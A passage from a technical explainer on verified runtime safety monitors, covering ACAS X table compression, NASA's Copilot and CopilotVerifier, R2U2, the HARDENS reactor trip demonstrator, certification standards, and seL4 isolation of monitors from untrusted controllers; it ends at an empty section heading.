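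Christensen and colleagues built Safety Nets for two simplified, open-source relatives of ACAS X. The horizontal Safety Net is 4.76 MiB (a MiB is about 1.05 megabytes). The vertical one is 222.83 MiB, and corrections make up nearly all of it, even though the network was right in 97.77 per cent of states.

Christensen and colleagues compare these sizes with the 4 gigabytes that the full ACAS Xu table needs. That comparison overstates the savings, because the simplified horizontal system has only 2.15 million states and the vertical one 36.5 million. A Safety Net returns an advisory without its scores, so a plain list with one byte per state would hold the same advisories in about 2.2 and 36.5 megabytes. On these examples, the network doesn't save any memory yet. Christensen and colleagues estimate that better encoding would cut the vertical system to 20 MiB. A network might save more on a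 full-sized table, but they have not built one.

Boniol and colleagues compress the actual ACAS Xu tables with *binary decision diagrams* instead of a neural network. These diagrams are flow charts of yes-or-no questions about the bits of the state, with identical branches merged. Five tables of 944 megabytes each shrink to between 1.8 and 2.8 megabytes each. Their total of 11.9 megabytes is less than the program storage of the Infineon car chip in the first section. The team checked the generated code against every table entry. On one small computer board, a lookup took 7 microseconds on average and 5.8 milliseconds at worst, compared with 514 microseconds and 16.4 milliseconds for a neural network.

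Part of the saving comes from discarding the scores. ACAS Xu needs them to combine its advice about each intruder when it faces several, and Julian and colleagues also use them to average over uncertain sensor readings. The diagrams handle only one intruder so far, so networks may still be useful with several.

### Checking a learned certificate during operation

Other researchers use a network to describe the safe set itself. The network outputs a number like the margin *h* in the Guardrails system on the X-62A. The network is a *safety certificate* if its output is negative in every unsafe state and the machine can never move from a state with a positive output to one with a negative output. Engineers normally have to prove both conditions for every state before use, which quickly becomes too slow as the network grows.

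In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) check the certificate only around the states the machine is about to visit. At each step, their monitor computes everywhere the machine could go within a set time, using a model of the machine and the limits on its commands. If that region includes an unsafe state, the monitor verifies the certificate along the part of the safe set's edge that the machine could reach. A failed check triggers a backup action. The monitor needs no access to the controller.

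The method was tested on a simulated satellite approaching another. A full check of a certificate with 8 layers of 16 units had not finished after two hours. The monitor checked up to 20 seconds ahead and took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, within a control interval of 100 milliseconds. With a larger certificate known to be faulty, it raised a warning in only 5 of 323 runs when it checked 4 seconds ahead, because most short stretches of flight never came near the faulty parts. When it checked 20 seconds ahead, it raised a warning in 181 runs.

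The low average checking time is encouraging, but the guarantee requires every check to finish on time, and checks take longest near the edge of the safe set. Henzinger and colleagues also acknowledge that the backup action may come too late if the machine is close to that edge. The certificate no longer has to be correct everywhere, but the model of the machine and the checking program become part of the trusted computing base.

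### When a network is defensible

A network inside a monitor is easiest to justify when it replaces a finite table, because engineers can compare the two at every entry and store the corrections. The system must also round each sensor reading to the nearest grid point, as ACAS Xu does, or the network will receive inputs that nobody has checked. Engineers should use a network only after exact compression has failed, since a decision diagram gives the same answers as the table with no corrections to store.

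The training process can stay outside the trusted computing base, because the full comparison checks its result. The trusted computing base includes the weights, the code that multiplies them, the corrections, the code that looks them up, and the processor's arithmetic. When two advisories have nearly equal scores, a different rounding rule can swap their order, so engineers should run the comparison on the same arithmetic the aircraft will use.

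A network that matched the development version of the table at every entry would also reproduce its mistakes, including the advisory for the climbing pilot to level off into the intruder's path. The table therefore needs its own safety analysis before anyone compresses it.

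## NASA's Copilot: proving that monitor code matches its specification

Engineers can check every entry of a compressed table against the original because the number of entries is finite. But most monitors are programs that read sensors repeatedly and store some information about past readings, and nobody can test every sequence of readings. To show that such a program follows its written rule, engineers need a proof that covers all sequences.

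NASA writes monitors for experimental drones and rovers in a language called Copilot, which is unrelated to Microsoft's AI assistant of the same name. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes CopilotVerifier, a tool that proves that the compiled monitor raises the same alarms as the specification.

### A thermostat from specification to C

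A Copilot specification consists of *streams*, which are sequences with one value per time step, and *triggers*, which are alarms that go off when a condition on the streams is true. Scott and colleagues use a thermostat as their example. A probe delivers the temperature as a whole number *r* from 0 to 255, and the monitor converts it to degrees Celsius:

temperature = *r* × 150/255 − 50

The monitor averages the last five temperatures. One trigger turns the heating on if the average is below 18 degrees, and another turns it off if the average is above 21. The monitor uses 19.5 in place of each missing reading until five have arrived.

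Copilot's compiler translates this specification into C, the usual language for microcontrollers. It rejects any specification that depends on future values or needs an unlimited history, so the C program can always run in a fixed amount of memory. The thermostat's program keeps its five temperatures in a *ring buffer*, an array in which each new value overwrites the oldest, and uses an index to mark the oldest. On a 32-bit microcontroller this takes 24 bytes, 20 for the temperatures and 4 for the index.

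In each step, the program averages the stored temperatures, calls an alarm handler if the average is outside the limits, overwrites the oldest temperature with the new reading and advances the index by one. The program has no loops or recursion, because the compiler writes out the sum of five numbers as four additions. Each step therefore always finishes, and engineers can calculate an upper limit on how long it takes.

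Suppose the first two readings are 150 and 95, which are 38.2 and 5.9 degrees:

| Step | Average of stored temperatures | Alarm | Temperature stored afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.5 | None | 38.2 |
| 2 | 23.2 | Heating off | 5.9 |
| 3 | 20.5 | None | Next reading |

### One proof for every step

The proof relies on a relation between the specification and the C program's memory: the ring buffer, read from the index onwards, contains the same five temperatures that the specification uses at that step. CopilotVerifier first proves that this relation holds at the start. For the thermostat, it has to check five pairs of values, all 19.5.

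It then proves that every step preserves the relation. The five stored temperatures can have any values *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* and *e*, and the new one can have any value *x*. In the specification, the window moves along by one to become *b*, *c*, *d*, *e*, *x*. The C program overwrites *a* with *x* and moves the index to *b*, so reading from the index also gives *b*, *c*, *d*, *e*, *x*. Since the relation is true at the start and every step preserves it, it is always true. Computer scientists call this step-by-step match a *bisimulation*.

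CopilotVerifier does this automatically. A tool called Crucible runs the compiled C code on symbols instead of numbers and produces formulas for the results. A solver then searches for values that would make the specification and the program differ. If there are none, the goal is proved. A thermostat step produces 44 goals. Ten concern the stored values, and 30 check that the program never reads or writes outside its array. The last four check that each alarm goes off in both versions or in neither, and passes on the same temperature.

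Scott and colleagues check the compiler's output each time instead of proving the compiler correct once. Fully verified compilers have taken teams several years to build, whereas CopilotVerifier took just under one. However, every new monitor needs a new proof, and the tool sometimes fails to prove a correct monitor. For example, a specification may read a two-element array using an index that alternates between 1 and 0. The index is always valid, but the proof starts from an arbitrary step, where the index could have any value. The engineer has to add the index's validity as an assumption, which the tool accepts without proof.

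### Bugs in the compiler

Trying CopilotVerifier on Copilot's test examples exposed at least eight bugs in Copilot. Some generated programs accessed memory outside their arrays, some were invalid C, and others computed something different from the specification. In one case, the C version of the function that returns a number's sign gave 1 for zero instead of the 0 given by the specification. A monitor that used this function to tell whether a drone was climbing would have treated level flight as a climb.

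Copilot's developers have fixed all of these bugs. They also test Copilot with many random inputs, but Scott and colleagues think such tests would probably have missed some of the memory errors. The bugs are a good reason to check the generated code, since a reviewer who read only the specification could not have found them.

### Aircraft separation and the Langley drones

A more realistic monitor warns a drone when it is no longer "well clear" of another aircraft. It takes the relative position **s** and relative velocity **v** in the horizontal plane and computes the time until the two aircraft are closest:

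*t* = −(**s** · **v**) / |**v**|²

Suppose the other aircraft is 3,000 metres to the east and 400 metres to the north, and the gap to the east is closing at 100 metres per second. Then *t* is 300,000 / 10,000 = 30 seconds, and the aircraft will pass 400 metres apart. If the limits are 600 metres and 35 seconds, the horizontal test reports a violation. The alarm goes off only if a similar test on altitude also reports a violation.

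This monitor uses only the current readings, so it needs no ring buffer. The only substantial goal left to prove is that the alarm goes off in the C program exactly when it does in the specification. The formula is large, but the solver proved it in less than a second.

NASA's Langley Research Center has also flown Copilot monitors on drones. The monitors warned of dangerous mode changes before they happened, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal, but did not take control. To justify flying them, the team supplied CopilotVerifier's proof that the code was correct. The team used measurements and random tests to show that the monitors stayed within their time and memory limits and would not crash.

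### What the proof takes on trust

The trusted computing base still includes several things besides the processor:

- The C compiler. CopilotVerifier examines the intermediate code that the Clang compiler produces with optimisation off. Engineers may build the flight version with other settings or another compiler, and the proof doesn't cover the difference.
- The models of both languages. Crucible's developers have tested its model of the intermediate code on many problems from a verification competition. For the model of Copilot, there is only careful engineering and manual comparison with Copilot's interpreter.
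- Arithmetic with fractions. The tool normally treats each such operation as a black box and proves only that both versions apply the same operations in the same order. This is partly why the separation proof was so fast. Rounding could still decide whether an alarm goes off when two aircraft are right at the limit.
- The alarm handlers. Engineers write these separately, and the proof assumes that they don't crash or overwrite the monitor's memory.

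The last item matters a lot for run-time assurance because the handler would start the backup action. CopilotVerifier can prove that the program calls the braking routine at the right step, but not that the routine applies the brakes. The proof also treats time only as a sequence of steps, so it doesn't show that the surrounding software runs each step on time.

### Proving that the rule is safe

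Scott and colleagues distinguish *verification*, which shows that the code matches the specification, from *validation*, which shows that the specification is what people wanted. The thermostat averages five readings to guard against noise, but if four of them are 19.5 degrees, a single false reading above 27 raises the average above 21 and turns the heating off. The C program has the same weakness, and CopilotVerifier correctly accepts the program because it matches the specification.

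Validating a run-time assurance design means showing that the switch to the backup action always comes early enough. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, prove a general rule for this in PVS, a theorem prover for which NASA maintains a library of proofs. The rule uses a *switch property*, a condition that is true only inside the safe set. For the car in the first section, it means having at least the stopping distance left. An engineer has to prove three conditions:

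1. At the start, the machine is safe, and either the monitor's check passes or the switch property holds.
2. While the controller is in charge and the monitor checks often enough, the machine stays safe, and the switch property holds whenever the check fails.
3. Once the switch property holds, the backup action keeps the machine safe for as long as it runs.

A PVS proof shows that these conditions together make the whole system safe. The controller can remain a black box as long as there is a limit on what it can physically do, such as a maximum acceleration.

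Slagel and colleagues tried the rule on a vehicle braking before a wall, and found during the proof that they had to limit the time between checks. For example, when the car in the first section is travelling at 10 metres per second, its monitor requires about 11.6 metres to the wall, assuming that up to 0.1 seconds can pass before the brakes take effect. If a busy processor stretches this delay to 0.5 seconds, the car may need 18.6 metres to stop, and so hit the wall.

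*A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, by the same team (Slagel, White and colleagues), applies the rule to three drone tasks: following another drone, sidestepping an oncoming one and staying inside a circular airspace. In the airspace case, an untrusted controller flies the drone in an inner circle. When the drone enters the ring around that circle, the backup action turns it to face the centre and then flies it straight there. The ring must be as wide as the distance the drone can cover between checks plus twice its turning radius. A drone flying at 20 metres per second, with one check per second and a turning radius of 40 metres, needs a ring 100 metres wide.

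The formula printed for the following drone looks wrong, however, because the distance it requires shrinks as the time between checks grows. Suppose both drones fly at 10 to 20 metres per second, the follower can slow by 5 metres per second every second, and the monitor checks once a second. The formula then requires 7.5 metres on top of the minimum spacing. But a follower flying at 20 metres per second can gain 10 metres on a leader flying at 10 before the next check, before it begins to brake. The file that PVS checked may differ from the printed version, and the proof covers only the file. If an engineer copied the printed formula into Copilot, CopilotVerifier could still prove that the C code implements it.

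VeriPhy, which Bohrer, Tan and colleagues presented in 2018, avoids this copying step. It starts from a model that engineers have proved safe in KeYmaera X, the prover used for ACAS X. It then uses ModelPlex, which, according to *Monitoring Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), produces verified components that check the controller's decisions and whether the surroundings behave as the model assumes. VeriPhy replaces exact numbers with ranges that a processor can compute, so that rounding can't turn a failed check into a pass. A compiler with its own correctness proof produces the machine code, which Bohrer's team ran on commodity robot hardware. This chain has fewer gaps than Copilot's, but engineers must first model the machine's physics and prove the model safe, which is much more work than writing a few streams.

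### Other monitors for small hardware

Many rules involve deadlines, such as "if the GPS signal is lost, the drone must begin to land within five seconds". R2U2, a monitoring system from Iowa State University, handles such rules in a *temporal logic*, a notation for statements about the order and timing of events. Adding a deadline to "the drone eventually lands" makes it a safety property, because a monitor can detect a violation once the deadline passes. A monitor that waits until then can diagnose the failure but not prevent it, so a rule meant to protect the drone needs a deadline early enough to leave time for the backup action.

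R2U2 is a fixed program that reads its rules as data, so engineers can load new rules without recompiling it, whereas each Copilot monitor is a new program. In *Towards a Safe, Verified Runtime Monitor for Embedded Systems*, Aurandt, Jones and Rozier rewrote R2U2 in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. While working out proofs by hand, they found mistakes in earlier versions. One queue-reading routine never returned anything from a queue with a single slot. Such problems had gone unnoticed because the software made every queue two slots longer than necessary.

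Aurandt and colleagues also used an automatic checker, Verus, on the code for 25 of R2U2's operators. Verus found places where a sum could exceed the largest number the program could store. Rust's release builds normally wrap such a result around, much as the Therac-25's counter did, so the team changed the code to stop the sum at the maximum and set a warning flag. Verus could not handle some of the code, including fractions, so testing had to cover those parts.

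R2U2 also runs on *FPGAs*, chips that engineers can rewire after manufacture. Robonaut2, a humanoid robot on the International Space Station, kept freezing mid-task because it could not distinguish drift in a knee sensor from other faults. In *Embedding Online Runtime Verification for Fault Disambiguation on Robonaut2*, Kempa, Zhang and colleagues used R2U2 to tell these faults apart. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* pairs R2U2 with statistical analysis to monitor a neural network that tracks a centreline.

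A single rule needs very little of an FPGA. In *Heterogeneous Runtime Verification of Safety Critical Cyber Physical Systems* (2020), a rule written in TeSSLa, another monitoring language, took up less than 2 per cent of a small chip's logic. But FPGAs are slower than purpose-built circuits, and rewiring them takes time. *Dynamically Reprogrammable Runtime Monitors for Bounded-time MTL* (Hebballi, Poptani and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a fixed circuit that reads its rule as a short string of bits. It can sit on the same chip as the processor it watches and would occupy about 0.14 per cent of a typical one. The researchers have simulated the design but not manufactured it. Loading a rule into a small version took 41 clock cycles. The monitor is tamper-proof only if the controller has no access to the pins that load the rule.

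Engineers can also write the program itself in a proof assistant. *From Rocq to Metal* (Bergeron and Gorna, 2026) describes how to do this with Rocq, formerly called Coq, for Cortex-M processors, which are common in microcontrollers. Programs extracted from Rocq usually need too much memory for these chips, so the team built Encore!, a compact interpreter. With it, all eight test programs fitted in 50 kibibytes of working memory, while CertiRocq, an existing tool, ran out of memory on the larger inputs.

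Bergeron and Gorna have not proved their compiler or interpreter correct, so both stay in the trusted computing base. They demonstrate Encore! with a toy app that signs transactions on a Ledger hardware wallet, and prove that the app never drops or reorders data while reading a transaction. Encore! sometimes has to stop and clear unused memory, which also makes it harder to bound a monitor's response time.

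| Monitor or tool | Space | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot thermostat | 24 bytes of data | One short function per step |
| R2U2 in Rust, on a 48 MHz microcontroller | Fits in 48 KB of working memory | 2.5 to 8.0 milliseconds per step on average |
| One TeSSLa rule on a small FPGA | 319 of 17,600 lookup tables and 316 of 35,200 registers | Not reported with these figures |
| Hebballi and colleagues' circuit, for up to 16 true-or-false inputs | 0.55 mm² | 1.25 billion observations per second |
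| Encore! | Fits in 50 KiB of working memory | Up to 10 times as many instructions as CertiRocq |

R2U2's times are for sets of 16 to 35 rules, and they are short enough for many machines. But they are averages, and a safety argument has to be based on worst-case times.

### What civil aviation authorities accept

Software on certified airliners normally has to follow DO-178C, a standard that sorts software into five levels by the worst effect of a failure. Developers of Level A software, whose failure could be catastrophic, must trace code to requirements and show by testing that each condition in the code can change the outcome of the decision it belongs to. The thermostat's two comparisons are easy to test this way. Such tests show little about a neural network, because a few inputs can run all of its code without revealing how it behaves on others.

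A supplement, DO-333, lets developers use mathematical proof in place of some reviews and tests. They must justify the proof's assumptions and still do some testing on the real hardware. If a tool's answer replaces a human check, they must also justify trusting the tool. Scott and colleagues report that formal proof still has few successful examples in safety-critical practice. CopilotVerifier can print every goal with its formula and a plain description so that an auditor can follow the argument, but the team is still working out what auditors will accept. NASA has gained useful experience from using Copilot's code in missions, but it did so under its own software rules, not civil certification.

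ASTM International has a standard for run-time assurance, F3269, whose 2021 edition covers aircraft systems that contain "complex functions". In such a system, the monitor, the switch and the backup action need the strict evidence. An ASTM standard is not law, so an applicant still needs the aviation authority to accept F3269 for their aircraft.

Aviation authorities have moved cautiously on machine learning. The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) 2024 roadmap separates *learned* systems, whose training ends before they enter service, from *learning* systems, which keep changing in use. The FAA proposes to start with low-risk uses and build on experience. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a second edition of its guidance the same year, covering systems that assist people or work in a team with them, but not fully autonomous systems or those that learn in flight.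 In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first formal proposal for trustworthy AI in aviation.

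## A reactor trip system verified down to the hardware

CopilotVerifier's proof covers neither the final machine code nor the processor that runs it. Engineers on HARDENS, a demonstration project for nuclear power plants, started from a regulator's requirements in English and tried to extend the proofs down to the processor. They built a *reactor trip system*, which shuts down a nuclear reactor when a measured value passes a limit.

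In a typical pressurised-water reactor, electromagnets hold control rods above the core. The trip system measures a few quantities, such as pressure and temperature, and compares each with a fixed limit called a *set point*. If a reading passes its set point, the system cuts the power to the magnets, and the rods drop into the core and stop the chain reaction within seconds. The fuel still gives off heat afterwards, so other systems must keep cooling it.

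At the Darlington plant in Ontario, a computer separate from the trip system controls the reactor in normal operation. *Formal Verification of Nuclear Systems* (Lawford and Wassyng, 2012) describes this arrangement as the separation of safety and control. If a learned model took over control, the trip system could stay unchanged, like the X-62A's safety trips, provided that the analysis behind the trip set points covered everything the model could command.

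### Why four channels can fail together

A broken sensor could leave the reactor unprotected, so plants install several *channels*, each with its own sensors and electronics. A common arrangement has four channels and trips the reactor when at least two of them signal a trip. Requiring two signals instead of one reduces shutdowns caused by false alarms. If each channel has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm at a given moment, the chance of shutting down a healthy reactor is 3.9 per cent when one signal is enough and 0.06 per cent when two are required. Lawford and Wassyng point out that unnecessary trips are expensive because coal or gas plants have to make up the lost power.

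Now suppose that each channel has a 0.01 chance of missing a real emergency and that the channels fail independently. The vote fails only if three or four channels miss the emergency, which has a probability of

4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴ ≈ 0.000004

That is about 4 times in a million. With one channel out of service for maintenance, the other three would fail about 3 times in 10,000.

Real channels are not fully independent, because a flood, a badly calibrated test instrument or a design error can disable all of them together. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*. If 5 per cent of channel failures affect all four at once, the vote fails with a probability of at least 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. This is more than 100 times the earlier figure, and adding more identical channels would not help.

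A design flaw is an especially serious shared fault because every copy has it from the start. If an engineer enters a pressure limit of 175 bar instead of 165, none of the four channels will signal a trip at a dangerous pressure of 170 bar.

The usual remedy is *diversity*, adding a second system that works differently. Darlington has two shutdown systems, each with three channels. The systems differ in their hardware, programming languages, development teams and the way they stop the reactor. Suppose each system needs two of its three channels to vote for a shutdown, and 5 per cent of channel failures again affect every channel in a system. Each system then fails about 8 times in 10,000. If the two systems fail independently, both fail together only about 6 times in 10 million.

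Independent failure is hard to guarantee. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that people had written separately from one specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Diversity still helps, but multiplying the two failure rates probably overstates how much.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has worried since the 1960s about faults that disable redundant systems. Its 1993 policy required plants to have a diverse backup for any safety function that a common fault could disable. According to the American Nuclear Society, a National Research Council committee later endorsed the NRC's position and advised the agency to keep treating common-cause software failures as credible. ONR, the British nuclear regulator, sees strong potential in Rolls-Royce's plan to back up the main protection system of its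 small reactor with a hard-wired system.

### The complaint about slow reviews

American plant operators have long complained that the NRC's reviews of digital protection systems take too long, cost too much and have uncertain outcomes. They also find the guidance on diversity too prescriptive. NRC staff report these complaints and respond to them in *Correct-by-Construction Reactor Protection Systems* (Birla, Carte and colleagues, 2024).

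The operators want to use risk analysis to show that a failed protection system would add little risk to the plant as a whole, so that the regulator could accept weaker evidence. Birla and colleagues answer that diversity compensates for what nobody knows about the system. A plant with less diversity would need a better risk analysis, and they expect developing one to be "a long road". In *From abstract performance-based regulatory requirements to verifiable engineering requirements* (Birla and Carte, 2025), two of the staff members also question whether different functions and systems in a plant are as independent as such analyses assume. This objection is serious because, in the four-channel example, an analyst who wrongly assumed independence would underestimate the failure rate more than 100-fold.

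The Commission has since partly accepted the operators' position. In *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, Veil writes that the staff asked for permission to accept risk-informed arguments about how much diversity a system needs. Under the NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems*, applicants may use such arguments but must still analyse every postulated common-cause failure. The NRC then proposed matching guidance for its reviewers, which also covered design techniques other than diversity, and issued the new guidance as *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024).

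Birla and colleagues are also investigating whether better evidence could make reviews faster. In a *correct-by-construction* design, engineers produce mathematical evidence at each step instead of relying mainly on tests of the finished product. The staff hope that this can provide the required assurance at lower cost and in less time, which they admit is "contrary to popular belief". They have hope because the logic of a protection system is simple and because defects cost far more to fix when engineers find them late, although the cost data come from other industries.

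### How HARDENS links English to circuits

In 2021 the NRC hired Galois, an American company that specialises in formal verification, to test the idea. It asked for a model of a simple protection system and a detailed design for one circuit card. Galois went further and built a working demonstrator, finishing most of the work by June 2022. According to Galois' *How Do You Modernize Safety Critical Designs in Nuclear Power?*, this took nine months and cost a "tiny fraction" of what a typical system costs. The article gives no dollar figure, and the comparison is uneven because a demonstrator doesn't have to be licensed or installed in a plant.

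The demonstrator's design has three RISC-V processor cores on one chip. RISC-V is an open instruction set that anyone may implement and inspect. Galois used a development board with a mid-sized FPGA of about 84,000 lookup tables. The steps below come from Galois' public *HARDENS* repository.

| What the engineers wrote | Language or tool | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| System description in precise English | Lando | Links to the NRC's request and industry standards |
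| Architecture | SysMLv2 | Links to the description |
| Formal requirements | FRET | Proved consistent, complete and possible to meet |
| Model of the whole system that engineers can run | Cryptol | Checks and proofs that it meets the requirements |
| Critical components in C | Frama-C and SAW | Proved to match the model and each other |
| Processor core | Yosys | Proved to follow the RISC-V instruction set |
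| Three-core chip | Bluespec SystemVerilog | Tests generated from the model |

The proofs about requirements can reveal mistakes before anyone writes code. Suppose one rule requires a trip whenever the pressure exceeds 165 bar, and another forbids trips during maintenance. A solver would find that the rules conflict if the pressure rises to 170 bar during maintenance. It could not show which rule to change, or that 165 bar was the wrong limit.

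In the C code, each function has a *contract*, a precise statement of what it must return. The function that operates an actuator takes a byte in which two bits hold the results of two votes. Its contract requires the actuator to fire exactly when at least one of those bits is set, so it must fire for 192 of the byte's 256 possible values. Testing could cover all 256 values, but functions with larger inputs need a proof.

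A processor instruction that adds two 32-bit numbers, for example, has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, and testing a billion pairs per second would take 585 years. A solver can cover them all by working with symbols instead of specific numbers, as CopilotVerifier does for C code. Such checks on processors usually cover every sequence of instructions up to a fixed number of clock cycles, so they can miss a bug that takes longer to appear.

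This removes much of the processor's logical design from the trusted computing base, which still includes the verification tools, the software that turns the design into an FPGA configuration, and the physical chip. Because a correct circuit can still break, Buzhinsky (2019) included hardware failures and communication delays in a model of the protection system for a proposed American version of the European Pressurized Water Reactor. To keep the analysis manageable, the study considered only single failures, as Finnish rules require, so it did not cover a fault that affects several channels at once.

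### Two versions of the same logic

HARDENS has two versions of some components for redundancy, one generated automatically from the Cryptol model and one written by hand. Galois proved that the two versions are equivalent.

Because the two versions are proved to give the same answer for every input, they share any mistake in the model, such as a wrong pressure limit. The second version does not provide the kind of diversity that Darlington has, but it can still help with faults outside the proof, such as a compiler bug that affects only one version.

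Galois reports that nuclear specialists used HARDENS in a 2023 series of workshops, run by Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, to explore whether correct-by-construction methods could make diverse versions unnecessary. The case for dropping diverse versions is strongest for coding errors, which a proof can rule out in every channel at once, but weak for mistakes in the requirements.

### What Galois only tested

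The processor proof covers a single core. When Galois wrote its repository's summary of the first stage, it had only sketched the three-core chip and had not yet put it on the FPGA. Galois planned to test the complete chip. Its later *HARDENS* project page lists the three-core chip as "formally assured hardware", but the repository describes only tests of the complete chip. Tests may miss faults that arise when cores exchange data at an unlucky moment, similar to the race condition in the Therac-25.

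Generated code also made up only a small part of the system. By the end of the first stage, Galois had generated a "small handful" of critical components and had done no security engineering.

Robin Bloomfield, a specialist in safety arguments, examined the evidence from outside the project. His team organized it into an *assurance case*, a structured argument that a system is dependable enough for a particular use. Bloomfield (2024), in *Assurance 2.0 and Clarisssa tool chain*, calls HARDENS an impressive demonstration but notes that parts of it were incomplete. In some places the project supplied instructions for producing evidence instead of the evidence itself, and Bloomfield's team assumed that the instructions would work.

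Bloomfield's team had doubts about several other points:

- **Translation between notations.** Some steps rested on copying a statement from one language into another, without a proof that the two meant the same.
- **Handwritten code.** The team questioned the requirements and specifications for the operator's display and the self-tests.
- **Independence.** It was hard to show that the design met the requirements for keeping its parts independent.

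Bloomfield adds that some of the doubts may come from misunderstandings or from the project's limited scope, and that the team did not judge whether HARDENS would be acceptable as a real trip system. Birla and colleagues say the gaps are mostly in secondary or supporting evidence. That may be fair for the trip logic, but independence is central to any argument about common-cause failure.

The NRC is funding further work on these gaps. Birla and colleagues expect that engineers in the nuclear industry may find the methods hard to use. They concede that no hazard analysis method they have tried can guarantee a complete list of hazards, and that the results depend heavily on the analyst.

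### What regulators have licensed

No regulator has licensed HARDENS. Its builders have moved on to SAFEFRAME, a project meant to help the NRC work out how to review such a system. Regulators have, however, licensed other protection software backed by substantial proofs.

Darlington is the clearest case. The utility, Ontario Hydro, wrote the original shutdown software first and then had to reconstruct its specifications to get it approved, which was slow and costly. In the 1990s it redesigned the software and made proof part of the process. One of the two shutdown systems had 84 inputs, 27 outputs and 40,000 lines of code, including comments. Engineers wrote the requirements as tables that plant experts could read, and checked that each table covered every case exactly once.

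Lawford and Wassyng report that the team used the theorem prover PVS to verify about 70 per cent of more than 200 functional blocks in the two designs. The team argued the rest by hand, including most timing questions. It also repeated by hand everything the tools had done, because an error in an unqualified tool could have hidden a fault. The regulator then audited samples of the work. The tools were still useful because the team could rerun all the block proofs overnight after any change.

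The team kept testing the real system because the proofs covered only models of it. Darlington's proofs also stopped well above the level of the processor's circuits.

Framatome, a French reactor company, has extended proof closer to the hardware in TELEPERM XS, its established platform for reactor protection. Control engineers draw a diagram from more than 100 types of ready-made block, and a program turns it into C. A second program, which shares no code with the first, checks every block, connection and ordering in the C against the diagram. CompCert, a compiler with a computer-checked proof that its translation preserves the program's meaning, then turns the C into machine code.

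The proof has gaps even there. In *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform*, Berard and Kreckel (2026) explain that CompCert used unproved code to expand one operation, copying blocks of memory. Their improved version comes with a proof of most of that step. On 82 of the platform's processors, it also made the routines that read input signals run 1.64 times as fast on average. Framatome has not yet added the change to its tools, and Berard and Kreckel expect the finished system will still need full testing.

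Some other protection systems, such as the HIPS platform sold by the American company Mirion, run no software. Their FPGA circuits carry out the trip logic directly, whereas the FPGA in HARDENS holds a processor that runs a program. The NRC approved the HIPS design in 2017 at the request of the reactor developer NuScale. Applicants can cite this approval, but it is not a licence for a plant.

Mirion (2026) argues that these chips are easier to review because they contain only the functions the plant needs, and nobody can alter their logic in service. The company also recommends using different types of FPGA in one system. If two of four channels use one type and a flaw in that type disables them, the other two can still trip the reactor when both work, which at the earlier failure rate is 98 per cent of the time. An error in the trip logic would still affect all four. In research that supports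 this caution, the NRC found that complex logic on FPGAs raises the same kinds of uncertainty as software.

Monitors that cannot trip anything may be quicker to get approved for American plants. *Security Hardened Cyber Components for Nuclear Power Plants* (Franusich, 2016) describes a formally verified monitor for a simulated water tank, which compares the tank's level with the flows in and out. When the level sensor drifted by 10 per cent, the monitor raised an alarm, while the ordinary controls let the tank run nearly dry. Certifying new control equipment often takes several years, but Franusich thinks that an existing rule for plant changes should allow monitors that only raise alarms. Operators would have to diagnose the fault and act on the alarm themselves.

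## seL4 on an unmanned helicopter: keeping the monitor apart from a compromised computer

The trip computers at Darlington are separate machines, so a fault inside the control computer can't change their memory. A drone may have no room for a second computer, and a carmaker may not want to pay for one. The monitor then has to share a processor with the controller. The controller could change the monitor's limits, use up the processor time the monitor needs, or bypass it and send commands directly to the motors. In the Therac-25, the set-up code accidentally overwrote the monitor's data.

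A *separation kernel* is a small operating-system kernel that should make all of this impossible. The computer scientist John Rushby proposed it in 1981 as a way to isolate programs on one processor as fully as if each had its own computer, with connections only where the designer put them. seL4 is a general-purpose kernel that engineers can configure this way, and it has unusually thorough proofs. In a test for the US military, hackers who controlled part of an unmanned helicopter's computer could not affect the helicopter's flight.

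### How one processor can hold two isolated programs

seL4 isolates memory with the help of the processor, which looks up every address a program uses in a table that only the kernel can edit. If the controller's table has no entry for the monitor's memory, the controller has no way to read or write it.

A program needs a *capability* to use anything outside its own memory. A capability is a token that identifies one object and lists what the holder may do with it. The kernel stores these tokens, so programs can't forge them. A designer could give the controller a capability to send messages to the monitor, and give only the monitor a capability to use the motors. This would provide complete mediation, because every motor command would have to pass through the monitor.

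The kernel can also limit each program's processor time. *seL4* (Heiser, 2026) describes a control loop that needs 20 milliseconds of processing in every 100. A network driver must be able to interrupt it, or the machine will lose data. The kernel therefore lets the driver run first, but for no more than 2 microseconds in every 10. If the driver always takes its full 20 per cent and nothing else interrupts, the loop still finishes in 25 milliseconds. A similar cap on an AI controller would guarantee the monitor its share of processor time.

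Airliners use a more rigid scheme, set out in ARINC 653, a standard for avionics operating systems from the 1990s. It divides the software into partitions, each with a fixed area of memory and fixed time slots in a repeating schedule. Suppose the schedule lasts 100 milliseconds and the monitor has one 10-millisecond slot. The controller can't take that slot even if it crashes, but the monitor doesn't run for the other 90 milliseconds, in which a car at 10 metres per second travels 0.9 metres. Ten evenly spaced slots of 1 millisecond would cut the gap to 9 milliseconds but would require more switching between programs.

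seL4's confidentiality proof used to require a similar schedule, built into the kernel for the life of the system. In June 2026, Proofcraft (2026), a company that maintains the proofs, announced a verified way to change schedules while the system runs. A machine can now have long slots while it starts up and short ones in operation.

ARINC 653 specifies how partitions should behave, but it doesn't show that a particular operating system implements them correctly. Suppliers usually try to show that with reviews and tests. Heiser points out that researchers have found critical vulnerabilities in three commercial systems built on small kernels, though not necessarily in the versions used on airliners.

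### What the proofs cover

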